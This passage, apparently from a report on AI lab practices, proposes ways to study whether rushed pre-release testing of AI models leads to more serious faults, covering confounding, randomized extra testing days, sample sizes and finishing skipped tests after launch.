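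Comparing fault rates after long and short tests would be misleading, because labs may test riskier models for longer. Suppose labs test routine models for ten days and later find serious faults in 10% of them, while they test novel models for 20 days and later find serious faults in 30%. Longer testing would seem to make models worse. The study should therefore compare the share of planned work that each lab completed, and separate major releases from minor ones.

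It could also use date changes unrelated to the model, such as a release moved forward because of a rival's launch. A delay caused by a server shortage would be less useful, because the shortage could slow the tests too. Labs could also give randomly chosen releases five more days of testing than they already require. This would give the clearest evidence of cause without taking testing time from any model.

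Suppose 20% of fully tested models have a serious fault and 40% of rushed ones do. The study would need about 80 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. If five labs each made six major releases a year, reaching 160 releases would take more than five years.

A quicker method is for each lab to keep a copy of the version it released, finish every dropped or shortened test after launch, and report the results. If labs left 60 tests unfinished in a year and the released versions later failed nine of them, the failure rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 27%. Each failure would be a fault that the lab might have caught by waiting. Outside evaluators who already have employee-like access at some labs could check that staff tested the released version and counted all the unfinished tests.
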